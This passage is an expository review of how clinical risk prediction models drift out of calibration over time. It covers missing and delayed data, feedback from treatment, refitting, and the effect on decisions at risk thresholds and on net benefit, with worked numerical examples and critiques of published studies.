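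In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 men have no affected relative and a 20% risk of cancer, 150 have a minor family history and a 24% risk, and 50 have a serious one and a 40% risk. The trial records "yes" for any family history, so the model learns a risk of 28% for "yes" and 20% for "no". The clinic records "yes" only for the 50 men with a serious history. The model gives these men a risk of 28% when their true risk is 40%, and gives the other 950 a risk of 20% when their average is 20.6%. In total it predicts 204 cancers, and 216 occur.

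The O:E ratio is only 1.06, so a hospital that changed its form might not notice the error in a yearly average. But the predicted risk is 12 percentage points too low for the 50 men with a serious family history.

More cores, new grading and different recording of family history could each help explain one model's underprediction. All three affect the error in the same direction, so its overall size does not show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take data on individual patients, such as how many cores each man had.

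### Admission, sedation and age

The delirium model overpredicted risk in a multinational study of intensive care, and the researchers pointed to differences in admission policies and sedation. Patients in a unit that admits people for routine observation after surgery are less likely to become delirious than those in a unit that admits only emergencies, and the model's predictors may not capture the difference. The depth and duration of sedation affect how likely and how severe delirium is, so if a hospital lightens its sedation over several years, the risk changes for patients with the same predictor values.

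In the Silesian registry, cancer patients became a larger share of admissions over time, while their odds of death relative to other patients roughly halved. Admission policy may have changed, with units accepting cancer patients who had a better outlook, but better cancer treatment could produce the same pattern.

A change in the patient population can also change how a predictor relates to the outcome. Two dementia models underestimated risk for people at low risk and overestimated it for people at high risk, and correcting the intercept did not fix this. The investigators attributed the problem to developing the models in a younger cohort than the one used to test them, because the relationship of dementia to body mass index and cholesterol changes with age. The same problem could arise at a single hospital if its patient population grows older.

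Most of these changes are slow, but *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) mentions a sepsis detection model that its users withdrew after the Covid-19 pandemic changed the patient data.

### Missing and late data in four working systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how daily hospital routines affect a model. It followed four systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, input definitions, thresholds or intended use during that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The three values in each table cell come from validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

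| System and outcome | Predictions | Event rate | c-statistic | Calibration slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 9% | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 410,000 | 6–7% | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C: confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 14–15% | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
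| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a CT or MR scan | 68,000 | 12% | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

In Systems A and B, calibration got worse before the ranking did. System A's c-statistic fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, and its interval (0.79 to 0.82) overlaps the one from validation (0.81 to 0.83). The calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and its intervals do not overlap.

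However, discrimination did not stay stable. By the later period, the c-statistic had dropped by 0.04 in System A, 0.05 in System B and 0.07 in System D. System D was also an exception to Kopanitsa's general conclusion that calibration changes first. Its c-statistic fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still 0.95, with an interval that included 1.

Kopanitsa then looked for measures that varied with the calibration slope. A negative number in the next table means that the slope tended to be lower when the measure was higher. The numbers are standardized, so their sizes can be compared.

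| Measure | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing at the time of prediction | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delay before data reached the model | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in event rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

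Kopanitsa uses the term "workflow-induced drift" for the effect of changes in how staff produce and deliver data. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and notes that staff had not yet completed. These inputs show that a patient is getting worse today. Age and sex are almost always on file, and the organization's patients probably changed little in two years, so demographics had little chance to contribute to the drift.

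Delayed and missing values should affect the slope differently. An out-of-date blood pressure behaves like a noisy measurement, and Luijken and colleagues showed that noisier predictors can lower the slope a great deal. A missing input that the software treats as normal may lower it much less. In the earlier model with two risk factors, losing one completely lowered the slope only to 0.92. The slope of 0.71 in System A therefore suggests that late or unreliable values mattered as well as missing ones.

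Whether staff record a value also depends on how ill they think the patient is. A worried doctor orders more tests, so a missing test can be a sign that the patient looks well. According to *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of prediction methods, how clinicians monitor patients varies between units and can change with guidelines. If a new rule makes a test routine, or a staff shortage delays it for everyone, a missing test no longer means the same thing.

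*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) groups missing data with faults that can make a model fail suddenly on a single patient. In the four systems, however, missing inputs and miscalibration both built up gradually, and gradual miscalibration is harder to notice than a sudden failure.

#### Did System A predict too high or too low?

Kopanitsa's negative intercept indicates overprediction if it is calibration-in-the-large, but not necessarily if it is the recalibration intercept. Kopanitsa reports the software used but not which intercept was calculated.

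The two readings of System A's intercept of −0.36 in the later period give opposite answers. If the slope was held at 1, the actual odds of transfer to intensive care were about 30% lower than predicted, so the model predicted too many transfers. If the intercept was estimated jointly with the slope, a predicted risk of 9% corresponds to an actual risk of about 12%, and a predicted risk of 50% to an actual risk of 41%. The predictions would then be too low for every patient with a predicted risk below about 22%, which is most patients on a ward where 9% have the event.

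The average prediction would be about 12% on the first reading and 7.5% on the second, with 9% of patients having the event. This rough calculation assumes that the predicted log-odds are normally distributed and takes their spread from the c-statistic and the slope.

It seems more likely that the intercept and slope were estimated together, though the evidence is thin. In all four systems they changed almost together, as they tend to when one regression estimates both. If so, the low and moderate predicted risks, which make up most predictions, were too low in every system.

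The answer also affects which cause is plausible. Missing signs of illness make a model underpredict, which fits the joint reading. Better care, including care that the system itself prompted, makes a model overpredict, which fits the other reading. Dividing the number of events by the sum of the predictions would settle which reading is correct.

#### How far the findings extend

All four systems belong to one organization, and their names and suppliers are confidential, so outsiders can't check how typical they are. Kopanitsa repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different system each time. The measures of missing and late data always explained more of the variation in slope (21% to 28%) than the population measures did (5% to 7%). The associations for missing inputs and delays kept the same direction in twelve alternative versions of the regression.

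These checks do not show that missing data caused the drift. The main analysis has fewer than a hundred observations, because each is one system in one month, and both missing data and miscalibration increased over time. Something else that worsened over the same months, such as pressure on staff, could produce the same association. The regression includes a term for time, but this helps less if the trend was not steady.

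The average slope dropped by 0.08 within the first three months, but part of this early fall may not be drift. Validation used stored records, which may have included laboratory results that were still pending when the live model made its predictions. That difference would have existed from the first day. The later fall, from 0.88 to 0.71 in System A, is better evidence of change over time.

The systems may also have influenced their own results. System A gave ward teams a list of patients to review, and it predicts transfer to intensive care, which doctors decide. A review could lead to an earlier transfer, which would make the prediction come true, or to treatment that made the transfer unnecessary. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it.

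### When using the model changes the outcome

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a 5% risk of kidney injury and 200 have a 20% risk. A perfectly calibrated model predicts these risks. Staff start treating everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, and the treatment halves their risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected injuries | Injuries before staff used the model | Injuries after |
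|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The treatment has prevented 20 injuries, so the model now appears to overpredict. The O:E ratio is 0.75, and among flagged patients the model predicts a 20% risk of injury when 10% are injured. The predictions are still correct for the risk patients would have without the treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure does not fall, the warning looks like a false alarm. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears, and clinicians may stop trusting a model that is helping their patients.

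The feedback in the ward example worsens the model's ranking of patients, because only flagged patients benefit. The calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.48 and the c-statistic from 0.66 to 0.57. If everyone's odds had fallen by the same factor, the slope would have stayed at 1 and the c-statistic would have barely changed. Strong feedback of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for the heart surgery series, in which the c-statistic held steady. It also cannot explain the drift of the Veterans Affairs kidney models, because Davis and colleagues built them from stored records long after clinicians had treated the patients.

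Weaker feedback is much harder to rule out. If the treatment lowered the flagged patients' risk only from 20% to 18%, the calibration slope would be 0.92 and the c-statistic 0.65. A hospital could easily wrongly attribute those changes to chance or slightly noisier data.

A fall in the c-statistic can be a sign that treatment helped patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for a model with a single yes-or-no predictor. They assumed that the mix of patients stays the same and that, before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. If doctors previously treated no one and now treat those at high risk of a bad outcome, a fall in the c-statistic means that the treatment helped, and a rise means that it did harm. The ward example fits this rule.

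More surprisingly, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before anyone uses it and while its predictions guide treatment, it has not changed patients' outcomes. In the example, the 200 flagged patients would still have to have 40 injuries, so treating them would have prevented none. They call such a model useless for decisions, which is a little too strong. It could let doctors spare low-risk patients an unpleasant treatment that was not helping them, and those patients would be better off even though their outcomes stayed the same.

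#### Predictions that make themselves true

Feedback can also hide an error. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After the hospital retrains the model on such patients, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. This prediction looks accurate, although some of these patients might have lived with ECMO.

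The standard measures cannot distinguish this from a correct prediction, because nobody sees what would have happened with treatment. The feedback therefore makes a harmful model look good, whereas in the sepsis example it makes a useful model look bad.

#### Feedback through the predictors

Using a model also changes the data it later receives. According to the review of informative presence, staff are far more likely to record the predictors a model needs once their hospital introduces it. A test that doctors used to order only for patients they were worried about may become routine, and a missing result then stops being informative.

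Treatment also changes the values themselves. QRISK3 predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that a high score can lead a doctor to prescribe a statin, which lowers the risk that the model predicted. In Britain, people should have a new cardiovascular risk assessment every five years, so the same person may be scored before and after treatment.

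A model that tries to account for treatment can count the benefit twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* gives the example of a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 who starts an antihypertensive and has a pressure of 130 at the next visit. If the model subtracts the full effect of the drug and also uses the lower pressure, its prediction is too low. The paper proposes that the model keep using 140 as an estimate of what the pressure would be without the drug.

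#### What happens when a hospital refits the model

Suppose the ward refits its model on the patients it has been treating. The new model predicts a 10% risk for patients who would have a 20% risk without treatment. This is below the 15% treatment threshold, so staff stop treating them, and their risk goes back up to 20%. The next refit puts their predicted risk above the threshold again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied this cycle mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assumed that each new model learns the risk exactly and replaces the old one, and that doctors intervene more when the predicted risk is higher. They showed that the predictions then either settle down or keep alternating between two values, depending on how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction.

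A patient might have an untreated risk of 20% and an actual risk of 20% minus half the prediction, because doctors try harder when the prediction is high. If each model is fitted to outcomes under the previous one, successive models predict 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and approach 13.3%. A prediction of 13.3% would be correct only because doctors respond to it. If the actual risk were 20% minus the whole prediction, the models would alternate between 20% and 0%.

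Refitting can also distort the estimated effect of a single predictor. In another of their examples, a model shows that a drug increases the risk of emergency admission to hospital, and doctors take patients off it. A new model fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will then underestimate the drug's risk.

Vaid and colleagues used real intensive care records to simulate repeated refitting. They divided the data into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some patients the model had correctly flagged. When they changed 5% of these outcomes, a single retraining lowered the c-statistic from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models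 tended to underestimate risk, whereas a frozen model would have overestimated it.

The size of that fall is hard to attribute to prevented deaths alone, because preventing one in twenty correctly flagged deaths should hardly affect a ranking. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk, and that these patients would die. Deaths among patients with the lowest predictions lower the c-statistic much more, so this assumption probably accounts for part of the loss. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that in the published version of the study, the proportion of survivors correctly left unflagged fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

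Using one model can also change the data used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model to prevent kidney injuries, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. Preventing half of the correctly predicted injuries removed 185 of these deaths from the records, and the new model's c-statistic was 0.83 instead of 0.86. This time the models overestimated risk, so the direction of the error depends on which model changed the data and which one was trained on it.

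#### Evidence from real use

Far fewer studies have measured this feedback in working hospitals than have simulated it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a case that Day and colleagues found while retraining a system already in clinical use. The system had influenced how people classified results, and those classifications became part of the data for the next version, which changed how well the updated model appeared to perform. Because the feedback came through human judgements rather than patients' health, the case confirms that a model can contaminate its own training data but doesn't show that prevented events cause calibration drift.

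The events a model prevents are hard to count because other things also change treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model, and only flagged patients receive it. In the hardest, the alert promotes a treatment that doctors already used, some patients who would once have received it no longer do, and a new standard of care or another AI system leads doctors to treat patients whom the model did not flag. The overall event rate then combines the effects of the model and everything else, and to separate them, a hospital needs to know who was flagged, who was treated and why.

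## What does calibration drift do to decisions made at a risk threshold?

A ward may decide to treat every patient whose predicted risk of kidney injury is at least 10%, after weighing the harms and benefits of treatment at that level of actual risk. If calibration drift has made the predictions too high, the ward will treat some patients whose actual risk is below 10%, even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

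### Where a risk threshold comes from

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating a patient who would not. For patients with risk p, treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B is at least (1−p) × H. The two sides are equal at the risk threshold t, which gives:

t/(1−t) = H/B

A ward that acts at a predicted risk of 10% implicitly judges that missing one kidney injury is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments, because a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. At a 20% threshold the number is four, and at 5% it is 19.

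*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows how a doctor might choose a risk threshold. A urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. For a preventive drug, the threshold can come from trial results. Suppose the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient at 10% risk, it prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

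Reasonable people can choose different thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) report that doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for recommending the more extensive operation for an ovarian tumour.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to score a model's decisions. With N patients, of whom the model flags TP who have the event (true positives) and FP who do not (false positives):

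net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1−t)

Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 patients at a 10% threshold, and 8 of the 30 have a kidney injury. At this threshold, nine unnecessary treatments offset the benefit of treating one injury, so the 22 unnecessary treatments offset about 2.4, and the net benefit is (8 − 2.4)/100 = 0.056. This is equivalent to treating 5.6 patients with an injury in every 100 and treating nobody unnecessarily.

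A model's net benefit is usually compared with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, which is always 0. A decision curve plots all three over a range of thresholds. Of 894 women assessed with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 414 with cancer and 164 without it were above the 10% threshold. The model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all the women the more extensive operation. The difference is small because about half of the women had cancer, so operating on everyone was already a good policy at that threshold.

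The next table applies the formula to the kidney model, whose predicted odds had become about twice the actual odds by year 5. It shows net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| Policy | Patients treated | With injury | Without injury | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, treat at 10% or more | 5,500 | 910 | 4,590 | 400 |
| Year 5, treat at 10% or more | 5,000 | 452 | 4,548 | −53 |
| Year 5, treat at 19% or more | 750 | 240 | 510 | 183 |
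| Year 5, treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5, treat everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | −556 |

By year 5, the ward would do better to treat no one than to use the model at its original cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 19% recovers 237 net true positives per 10,000 patients. The remaining fall, from 400 to 183, happened because there were half as many injuries to prevent, and recalibrating the model perfectly would not have avoided it.

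The example exaggerates the loss, because 4,250 patients have a prediction exactly at the cutoff and an actual risk of only 5%. In a real hospital, predictions are spread out, and some of the patients treated by mistake have an actual risk of 8% or 9%, so treating them does little net harm.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that using a model is better than treating no one only if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone only if the event rate among unflagged patients is below it. In year 5, 9.0% of the patients flagged by the kidney model had an injury, just under the 10% threshold, so using the model was worse than treating no one. The rate among unflagged patients was about 1%, so using the model was still better than treating everyone.

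### The effective threshold

The calibration regression with a free slope shows what actual risk a cutoff corresponds to. Suppose that patients with predicted risk p̂ have actual log-odds of α + b·logit(p̂), with b above 0. The model flags a patient when p̂ ≥ t, which is the same as logit(p̂) ≥ logit(t). Multiplying both sides by b and adding α gives:

α + b·logit(p̂) ≥ α + b·logit(t)

The left side is the patient's actual log-odds. The model therefore flags the patients whose actual risk is at least

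effective threshold = expit(α + b·logit(t))

where expit(x) = eˣ/(1+eˣ) converts log-odds back to a probability. To act at an actual risk of t, the clinician needs a cutoff of expit((logit(t) − α)/b) on the old model.

In the kidney example, α is −0.747 and b is 1. A predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.197, and −2.197 − 0.747 = −2.944, which is an actual risk of 5%. The ward means to accept nine unnecessary treatments per injury, but it now treats patients as if one injury were worth 19 unnecessary treatments. To treat at an actual risk of 10%, it would need a predicted-risk cutoff of 19%, because −2.197 + 0.747 = −1.450.

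The result differs when the slope has also changed. The table compares the kidney model with the earlier example, in which α was −0.8 and b was 0.6.

| Cutoff on the model | Actual risk, α = −0.747 and b = 1 | Actual risk, α = −0.8 and b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% | 31% |

In the last column, the miscalibration would hardly affect a ward that acts at 10%. A ward that acts at 2% would miss patients, because it would treat only those with an actual risk above 4.2%. To restore the 2% threshold, it would have to lower its cutoff to about 0.6%. A ward that acts at 50% would treat too many patients. The same model can therefore be safe for one decision and harmful for another at the same hospital, so calling drift "small" or "large" means little without specifying the threshold.

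α and b must come from the same regression. In the second example, combining the calibration-in-the-large of +0.17 with the slope of 0.6 would wrongly suggest that a 10% cutoff corresponds to an actual risk of 24%.

A smoothed calibration curve also gives this number, as its height at a predicted risk of t. This works even when α and b describe the curve poorly, provided the curve rises steadily. With either method, "actual risk" is the average for patients with that prediction, and individual patients' risks can differ from it.

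When a model underpredicts risk, patients reach the decision threshold at a higher actual risk than intended. In Bogotá, where EuroSCORE II had a calibration-in-the-large of 1.03 and a slope close to 1, a predicted risk of 4% corresponded to an actual risk of about 10%. A surgical team that wanted to discuss every patient with an actual risk above 4% would have missed many of them by applying that threshold to the predicted risk.

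*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that ranked patients well but whose predicted risks were far from the actual ones. The team built it with automated machine learning and tested it, unchanged, on 152 later patients. The c-statistic was 0.88, but the calibration intercept was −1.23 and the slope 0.58. If the intercept and slope were estimated together, patients at the study's 50% cutoff had an actual risk of about 23%. The sample is small, and overfitting is a likelier cause than drift because the event rate and the predictors had hardly changed. Either cause would have the same effect on decisions made at the cutoff.

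### Cutoffs chosen for their sensitivity

Many teams choose a cutoff that catches a given share of events, without deciding how much a missed event matters. In *Early Prediction of 90-Day Periprosthetic Joint Infection After Hip Arthroplasty*, for example, the team chose a cutoff with at least 90% sensitivity in patients treated from 2015 to 2022 and applied it unchanged to patients treated in 2023.

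If only the event rate changes, a fixed risk cutoff keeps its sensitivity, because the predictions among patients with the event are distributed as before. In the earlier example, where the event rate halved and nothing else changed, a 10% cutoff caught 91% of injuries both before and after. But the number of patients the ward treated per injury caught rose from 6 to almost 12. A hospital that monitored only sensitivity would miss this increase.

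The cutoff's sensitivity changes if the predictions themselves shift. If a new laboratory machine reads higher for everyone, more patients cross the cutoff, which raises sensitivity above 90% but also causes more false alarms. If a predictor goes missing and the software counts it as absent, some patients drop below the cutoff and the model misses more events.

Van Calster and colleagues (2024) object to choosing a threshold this way because a target such as 90% sensitivity can lead to very different risk thresholds, depending on the event rate and on how well the model separates patients. They make a similar objection to the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which some teams maximize to find a cutoff. The index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which implies that the best threshold equals the event rate. By that logic, a ward should halve its threshold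 when injuries become half as common, even if clinicians' views on the harm of treatment have not changed.

### Uses that drift spares and uses that it harms

A kidney specialist who always sees the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk loses nothing when overprediction preserves the ranking.

Even then, drift can hide a decline in the list's value. In year 5, the kidney model predicted that 375 of its 750 highest-risk patients would have an injury, and 240 did. The specialist still sees the right patients, but a manager who uses the predictions to decide how many specialists to hire would overestimate the need.

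Drift makes a model worse at informing patients about their own chances. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of predicting whether in vitro fertilization will lead to a live birth. Overestimating the chance gives couples false hope, while underestimating it can lead a couple with good prospects to accept treatment they did not need, with side effects such as ovarian hyperstimulation. The false hope does not involve a threshold, and good ranking does not help couples who want to know their own chance.

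Comparisons between hospitals also depend on calibration. They often use each hospital's O:E ratio for deaths, and a ratio below 1 looks like good care. By 2011, the ratio for heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland was 0.37, using the original EuroSCORE to predict deaths. A hospital with a ratio of 0.55 would have appeared to do far better than expected, although its mortality was about 50% higher than the average for similar patients.

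Comparing each hospital with the national ratio solves this problem only if the drift is the same at all levels of risk. With α at −0.8 and b at 0.6, a hospital where every patient has a predicted risk of 2% would have a ratio of 2.1, and one where every patient has a predicted risk of 50% would have a ratio of 0.62. The hospital with the sicker patients would look more than three times as good, even if both gave identical care.

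### How miscalibration lowers net benefit

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulation to study how miscalibration affects net benefit. In each dataset of 500,000 patients, they drew a single predictor from one normal distribution for patients with the event and another for patients without it. They calculated the correct risks, then distorted them by changing either the calibration-in-the-large (from −2 to 2) or the calibration slope (from 0.25 to 2). None of these distortions affected the c-statistic.

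In Van Calster and Vickers's study, miscalibration always lowered net benefit. They call a model harmful if its net benefit falls below that of treating everyone or treating no one. Overprediction sometimes made a model harmful at thresholds above the event rate, and underprediction sometimes did so at thresholds below it. Predictions that were too extreme could be harmful at thresholds on either side of the event rate. Predictions that were too close together never made a model harmful.

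Their main scenario has an event rate of 20% and a c-statistic of 0.76. Its net benefit can be calculated exactly, and the table gives it per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Correct risks | Overprediction (a = −1) | Underprediction (a = +1) | Better of treating everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 117 | 103 | 111 |
| 20% | 77 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 40% | 26 | −29 | 10 | 0 |

The overpredicting model is harmful at a 40% risk threshold, where doctors would do better to treat no one. At 10%, using it loses only 8 net true positives per 1,000 patients, because doctors using a correctly calibrated model would also treat most patients at that threshold. The underpredicting model is harmful at 10%, where doctors using it would fail to treat patients who should be treated.

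Van Calster and Vickers conclude that net benefit is less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold is close to the event rate. Miscalibration is less likely to make a model harmful there, because the model has the most value to lose, but the loss itself is not necessarily smaller. At a threshold of 20%, equal to the event rate, miscalibration in either direction reduces net benefit by 28 net true positives per 1,000, more than overprediction does at 10%.

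A model can therefore pass the test against both default policies and still do much worse than it should. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue that such a model should also be called harmful if recalibrating it would substantially improve its net benefit. This standard is more useful for a frozen model, because a hospital that already has the model can usually recalibrate it.

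Calibration errors far from the threshold do not change the decision. According to *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration of risks close to the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% and an actual risk of 40% gets the same treatment at either risk.

Van Calster and Vickers tested a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case the patient can avoid surgery. It was built on 150 patients in Norway and tested on 315 in Indiana. The c-statistic fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. The upper range probably matters more, because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that tissue is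 benign before leaving it in place. Recalibration removed the harm, but they recalibrated the model and measured the effect on the same 315 patients, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller in new patients.

### QRISK2 and NICE Framingham

*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared two cardiovascular models using the records of two million patients in 364 general practices, followed at some point between 1994 and 2008. At the 20% risk threshold, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men and NICE Framingham selected 206.

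NICE Framingham overpredicted men's risk by about 5 percentage points at all ages, so its 20% cutoff worked like a cutoff of roughly 15%. Collins and Altman found that NICE Framingham selected about as many men at 20% as QRISK2 did at 15%, and about as many at 15% as QRISK2 did at 10%. At the 20% threshold, QRISK2's net benefit was higher by the equivalent of finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

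These figures imply that about 15 (16%) of the 96 extra men per 1,000 selected by NICE Framingham would have had a cardiovascular event. That is below 20%, so by the standard of the time, treating them did more harm than good. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, a study of a multi-ethnic London cohort, reports a similar result. Framingham flagged 342 more people than QRISK2 and identified 58 more events, a rate of 17%. Its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 42% for QRISK2, so anyone who looked only at sensitivity would have preferred the model that overpredicted.

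Whether those extra men should have been treated depends on the threshold. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that UK guidelines now define high risk as 10% or more. By that standard, treating a group with a 16% risk is well justified. Overprediction had in effect lowered the threshold without anyone deciding to, and the guidelines later lowered it too. That agreement was luck and is no reason to leave a model miscalibrated.

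The comparison of QRISK2 with NICE Framingham is weaker evidence for the importance of calibration alone than it first appears. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) use it to show that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than one that ranks patients slightly better, and in their figures NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better. But Collins and Altman report that QRISK2's c-statistic was about 0.02 higher in both men and women aged 35 to 74. If so, QRISK2 also ranked patients better, and part of its advantage in net benefit came from that. The comparison also covers two models at only one time, so it shows the effect of miscalibration but not of drift.

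### Drift without a detectable loss of net benefit

Few studies have tracked net benefit over several years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tracked it for models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals: M, a community hospital, and H, which specializes in heart disease and diabetes. The team trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, using data up to 2017 at M and from 2017 to 2018 at H, and tested the models on each later year up to 2021.

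The c-statistics, all between 0.90 and 0.98, did not differ significantly between years. The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium at hospital M moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve at hospital H moved slightly. The kidney injury models stayed calibrated. Decision curves for different years did not differ significantly at the thresholds of interest (all P > 0.05), and the team concluded that the shift in calibration had no impact on clinical utility.

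The data do not support so strong a conclusion. At hospital M, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose every year, but the share with sepsis was the same at the end of the period as at the start.

| Hospital M, sepsis | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
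| c-statistic | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Alerts became 45% more common, and almost all the additional alerts were false. The team suggests that patients' records contained more observations each year, which raised predictions. Hospital H also recorded more each year, but its alert rates stayed stable, so the extra observations cannot be the whole explanation.

This change has little effect on net benefit because the sepsis cutoff was 2.67%, where a false alarm counts as only 1/36 of a missed sepsis case. The team chose the cutoff to make the rates of missed cases and false alarms as equal as possible, so a sensitivity of about 90% is consistent with the 2018 alert rate. On that assumption, net benefit fell from about 12.2 to 10.6 per 1,000 patients between 2018 and 2021, a drop of roughly an eighth.

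Hospital M contributed about 15,000 admissions a year, about 250 of them with sepsis. If the test allowed for chance variation in the number of sepsis cases, it had about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of that size. The team equalized the event rate across years before comparing the curves, and if this removed that variation entirely, the chance was about nine in ten. The paper gives no power calculation, and a P value above 0.05 is consistent with either no loss or a small one.

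Vickers and colleagues argue that significance tests are the wrong tool for this question. Someone choosing between two bus routes home should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. An estimate of the change in net benefit, with an interval, would be more useful to a hospital. Small differences in net benefit can add up over many patients. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'* (2026) converts an advantage of 0.8 per 1,000 patients into 8 more true positives per 10,000 operations. By the same conversion, the estimated loss at hospital M would be equivalent to missing about 23 sepsis cases a year.

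The weight on false alarms is also open to question. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues reasonably argue that most clinicians would accept many false alarms to avoid a missed sepsis, but their figure of 36 false alarms per missed case comes from balancing error rates, not from clinicians. If a ward considered nine false alarms as bad as one missed sepsis, the same alerts would be worth about +3.5 net true positives per 1,000 patients in 2018 and −2.5 in 2021. The conclusion that drift did no harm therefore depends on a threshold that was not chosen on medical grounds.

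The study is also limited because the team scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, as the records did not show when the condition began. The decision curves therefore do not describe decisions that anyone could have made in time. Several members of the team work for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops such models for hospitals, though the paper declares no conflicts of interest. Commercial restrictions prevent outsiders from checking the data or code.

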